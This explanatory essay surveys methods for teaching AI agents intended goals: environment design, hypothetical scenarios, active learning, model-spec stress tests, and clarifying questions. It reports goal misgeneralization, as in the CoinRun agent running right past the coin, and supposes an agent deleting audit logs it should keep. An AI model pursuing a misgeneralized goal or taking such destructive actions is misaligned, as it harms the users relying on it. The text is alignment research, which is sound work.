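In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a system infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations of a task and can change the environment in which the expert acts. One task is a maze with three goal squares and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations would reveal nothing about the other two. The system can move walls to make a different goal the nearest.

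It chooses the maze in which its current knowledge would serve it worst. Let $b$ be its probabilities over possible reward functions $R$, $V^{*}_{R,T}$ the best achievable score in environment $T$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ the score of plan $\pi$. The system solves

$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

The difference in brackets is called regret. For each environment, the system finds the plan with the lowest average regret, then picks the environment where that plan's average regret is highest. Like the value of information, regret doesn't depend on doubts that wouldn't affect what the agent should do.

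After three rounds of two demonstrations each, the system had located all three goals and most of the lava. Neither a fixed maze nor randomly generated mazes revealed all the goals. Some of the random mazes had no solution, so the expert's demonstrations there were wasted.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a larger maze and three simulated robots. Each approach had 50 demonstrations. The scores below come from environments where the expert had given no demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert's performance, and 0 matches random actions.

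| Where the expert demonstrated | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One fixed environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Choosing environments carefully clearly helped with Swimmer and in the maze, where random variation achieved almost nothing. With Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well as chosen ones, so variety alone may explain the improvement over a fixed environment. This matters in practice because random environments are much easier to produce than well-chosen ones.

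In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) use regret to help a designer revise a written reward function. Their system generates environments in which the current function would lead to bad behaviour. The system needs a realistic range of environments to draw from, and they describe obtaining one as an open problem.

A person can also judge behaviour that has never happened. ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, invents sequences of events and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

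- behaviour that its candidate reward models disagree about
- behaviour it expects to be very good, in case it is wrong
- behaviour it expects to be very bad, to learn what is unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already judged

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain why the system has to invent cases. One person would always minimise deaths, and another would never divert a trolley towards someone. They disagree only when diverting the trolley would kill someone but save a larger number, and ordinary experience contains almost no such cases.

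In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents that had learned from judgements of their own behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had deliberately put the trap far from the starting point in training and close to it in testing, so those agents had almost no chance to learn about it. The result shows how the method works, but not how much it would usually help.

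The simulated users in these experiments labelled everything from the correct reward function, so no scenario could confuse them. People may find invented scenarios harder to label. When Reddy and colleagues varied how realistic the scenarios had to be, the strictest requirement worked best for a car-racing game, while looser ones worked better in two tasks where the test conditions differed sharply from training.

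### Letting a model find the cases that matter

A model can also choose, from a collection of real cases, which ones a person should label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. If a model has seen only red squares and blue circles, it can't tell whether to sort by colour or by shape. A label for a blue square would show which one is intended.

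Their clearest test used photographs of birds. In training, 95% of land birds appeared against land and 95% of waterbirds against water, so a model could do well using only the background. The researchers trained a model on a small starting set and then let it request labels for the photographs it was least confident about. In the photographs used for testing, half the birds appeared against the opposite background. The model was 11 percentage points more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen photographs, and it matched that model's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels.

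The model had requested an unusually large share of the mismatched photographs, although nobody had told it that backgrounds were a problem. This worked only with pretrained models, which had already learned from a large set of other images. Models trained from scratch gained nothing or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to tell apart in the pretrained model's internal representations, which may explain the difference.

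The gains were smaller on three other datasets, at 1 to 9 points. The method also depends on what the collection contains. If every photograph had shown a bird against its usual background, the model would have had no mismatched photograph to request.

### Scenarios that test written rules

Companies that develop language models state part of a model's intended goal in written documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If the wording is ambiguous, the ambiguity may affect every user's agent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such problems.

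The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 pairs of them. Other models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. After adding versions that leaned towards one of the values and removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

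Twelve models from four companies responded to the scenarios. Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of these scores was the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether five OpenAI models' responses complied with the Model Spec. They used 1,000 scenarios from each group below, and counted a response as failing if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

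| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. Someone looking for faults in the document would therefore find such cases about 14 times as often in the high-disagreement scenarios.

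The document may not have caused every such case, because models from one company may share a weakness. The judges also agreed only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence of ambiguous wording, and they give examples of judges interpreting the same principle differently. But the disagreement also makes the percentages in the table less certain.

Developers can run the same kind of check on real conversations, as *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) does. Several models apply a written set of rules to the same conversations, and their disagreements show which sections need work. The paper uses models from different companies because models from one family share biases and can agree even when a rule is unclear.

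Disagreement between models shows where a rule is unclear but not what the rule should be. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewriting rules repeatedly until models apply them more consistently, and reports some initial success. But every model could take "old" to mean 30 days when the company meant a year, so a person still has to decide which reading is right.

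Having a model make that decision would be cheaper, but could discourage agents from asking. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), three researchers and a model judge labelled the same 50 responses to difficult requests. The model agreed with the researchers' majority view 84% of the time. The main pattern in their disagreements was that the model rewarded a definite answer with caveats where the researchers wanted the system to ask for clarification or decline to answer.

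People who write scenarios also overlook cases. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compares ten human-written training cases for an airline agent with ten generated ones. The human cases mostly involved requests that the agent should approve, while half the generated cases required it to refuse or check something first. In one generated case, the customer makes up a flight disruption, and the agent must look up the flight before offering anything. Ten cases are too few to show what people usually leave out, but a developer writing scenarios about log files could easily make the same mistake by including only files that are safe to delete.

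### What each method costs and covers

The two methods place the work on different people and fail in different circumstances.

| | Question during a task | Offline scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The user | Designers, experts or reviewers |
| When | When the agent notices a gap | Before anyone relies on the agent |
| Human time | Grows with the number of tasks | Mostly fixed, plus updates |
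| Unforeseen cases | Covered if the agent notices them | Covered only if the agent generalises correctly |
| Preferences | Suits personal ones | Suits shared ones |
| Safety while uncertain | Depends on the agent waiting or taking a reversible step | Mistakes in a hypothetical case do no harm |

Suppose a team designs and judges 200 scenarios at five minutes each, which takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If the agent would otherwise ask a one-minute question on a tenth of its tasks, users would spend the same 1,000 minutes answering questions over 10,000 tasks. They would spend only ten minutes over 100 tasks, so the scenarios would be a waste of time, but 10,000 minutes over 100,000 tasks, ten times as long as the team spent.

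This assumes that the scenarios make every question unnecessary. If they prevent only 60% of the questions, the break-even point rises to about 16,700 tasks. The comparison also leaves out computing costs, the burden of an interruption beyond the minute it takes, and the harm from mistakes. A single mistake, such as deleting a set of audit logs, could easily matter more than the difference in minutes.

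Scenarios couldn't replace questions about personal preferences, even with unlimited time to design them. If reviewers decide the case of the 60-day-old file by majority vote, their decision will be wrong for every developer in the minority, as with raters' votes in preference training. The agent can learn a developer's preference only from that developer or from evidence about them. But asking every developer whether to keep passwords private would waste their time, since nearly all of them would say yes.

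Offline scenarios are safer while people are still working out the goal, because people can judge a catastrophic deletion without anyone losing a file. But once the agent is in use, it may apply what it learned to a case the scenarios never covered, without checking. If it asks the user about the actual files, the user can look at them before answering.

None of these studies tests the two methods against each other on the same tasks. The GATE experiment comes closest, since it compared interviews with written descriptions and labelled examples. However, all its participants gave their answers before the test, and each supplied only their own preferences. A direct comparison could give each method 1,000 minutes of people's time, then measure how many tasks the agent completes and how often it breaks an unstated limit.

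### Can a question correct the wrong goal?

The strongest reason for using offline scenarios doesn't depend on cost:

1. An agent asks a clarifying question to resolve a doubt it has.
2. A model that learned the wrong goal in training may have no doubt about that goal.
3. Such a model may therefore never ask the question that would reveal its mistake, so the ability to ask is not enough to correct goal misgeneralization.

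The claim about doubt matters because, in the value calculation, a question has no value if no answer could change what the agent does. An agent can ask without a specific doubt, for example if its harness makes it ask "Is there anything I should leave alone?" before every deletion, but in that case the harness's designers had the doubt.

The standard example of a model with no uncertainty about its goal comes from CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of such failures and stresses that the agent keeps its skills while it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure only by the model's capabilities and behaviour, so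 by that definition it can happen even if the model has no internal representation of a goal.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested whether CoinRun agents performed better when they could ask a supervisor for help, and compared several ways of deciding when to ask. Help consistently improved performance. But when the decision depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, the agent could hardly have been unsure whether to fetch it.

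This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it comes from one game and from agents trained only to play it. A language model is trained on text about far more than its current task requires, so it would probably represent the equivalent of the coin. The bird experiment supports this objection, because pretrained models were least confident about many of the photographs that separated the two possible goals. But a model that represents an alternative may still not ask about it. In the CLAM experiments, text-davinci-002 could identify ambiguous questions but answered them anyway.

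A model can also ask many sensible questions while pursuing the wrong goal, so good questions don't show that its goal is right. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an assistant that learned to arrange a user's meetings in restaurants before a pandemic made the user no longer want to meet there. The assistant might ask "Italian or Thai?", which would help it choose a restaurant but wouldn't reveal that the user doesn't want to go to one. Similarly, an agent that learned in training to free as much disk space as possible could ask how old logs must be before it deletes them and never consider the audit logs.

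One reply is that training on varied scenarios could teach the model to doubt, or even teach it the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success in teaching the right goal. During training, a second system keeps changing the environment to maximise the agent's regret. An agent that only runs to the right has high regret when the coin is on the left, so training rewards the system for generating such levels and the agent for seeking the coin.

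The counterargument is that designers still have to foresee the rival goals, or at least the differences that would expose them. The second system can move the coin only if somebody made its position adjustable. It also needs a correct score for every level it generates. That is easy in a game, where the program can check whether the agent reached the coin, but no program can determine what a developer wants done with each file. The other methods also need some foresight. Zhang and colleagues needed a list of values, and the bird experiment needed some photographs of birds against the wrong background.

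This objection weakens the case for scenarios but doesn't restore the case for relying on questions. Designers don't have to foresee every wrong goal, because varying the coin's position exposes any goal that depends on it, including ones nobody has thought of. But they can't test a difference that never occurred to them and that their generator never produces by chance.

Written explanations may help in cases that examples don't cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could generalise from them differently and adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Training on a document that explains why some logs must be kept might therefore do more to protect audit logs than training on another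 hundred judgements about ordinary files, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Using both methods

An agent can use designed scenarios during a conversation, as in GATE, where GPT-4 invented email addresses for people to judge. Li and colleagues, who developed GATE, suggest combining such free-form examples with explicit measures of uncertainty or disagreement. An agent clearing logs could find the file that best distinguishes between the remaining interpretations of its instructions and ask, "Would you delete this one? It's 60 days old." The developer might find answering that easier than stating a rule, and could look at the file before replying.

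Written policies can also trigger questions. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an event-coordination system that checks whether each incoming message falls outside the user's policies. If a speaker asks to present by Zoom and no policy covers remote talks, the system should refer the case to the user. This check can prompt a question even when the agent is confident in its plan, so it partly answers the argument about doubt. However, a model must still recognise that no policy applies, and a broad policy such as "delete old logs" would seem to cover the audit logs.

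The user's answers could become scenarios for training and testing later versions of the agent. If a developer says that the audit logs must stay, the designers can add a folder containing audit logs to their test set. They would first have to separate shared rules from personal preferences, or the agent could apply one developer's 30-day cutoff to everyone. They could do this by having several people judge the same case. The designers can train the agent on answers that nearly everyone agrees on, and the agent should ask each user about the rest.

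A collection built only from answered questions would miss the cases in which the agent didn't think to ask. Users' corrections are more useful for finding those cases. For example, when a developer restores a deleted audit log and complains, the designers learn about a situation that neither they nor the agent had considered.
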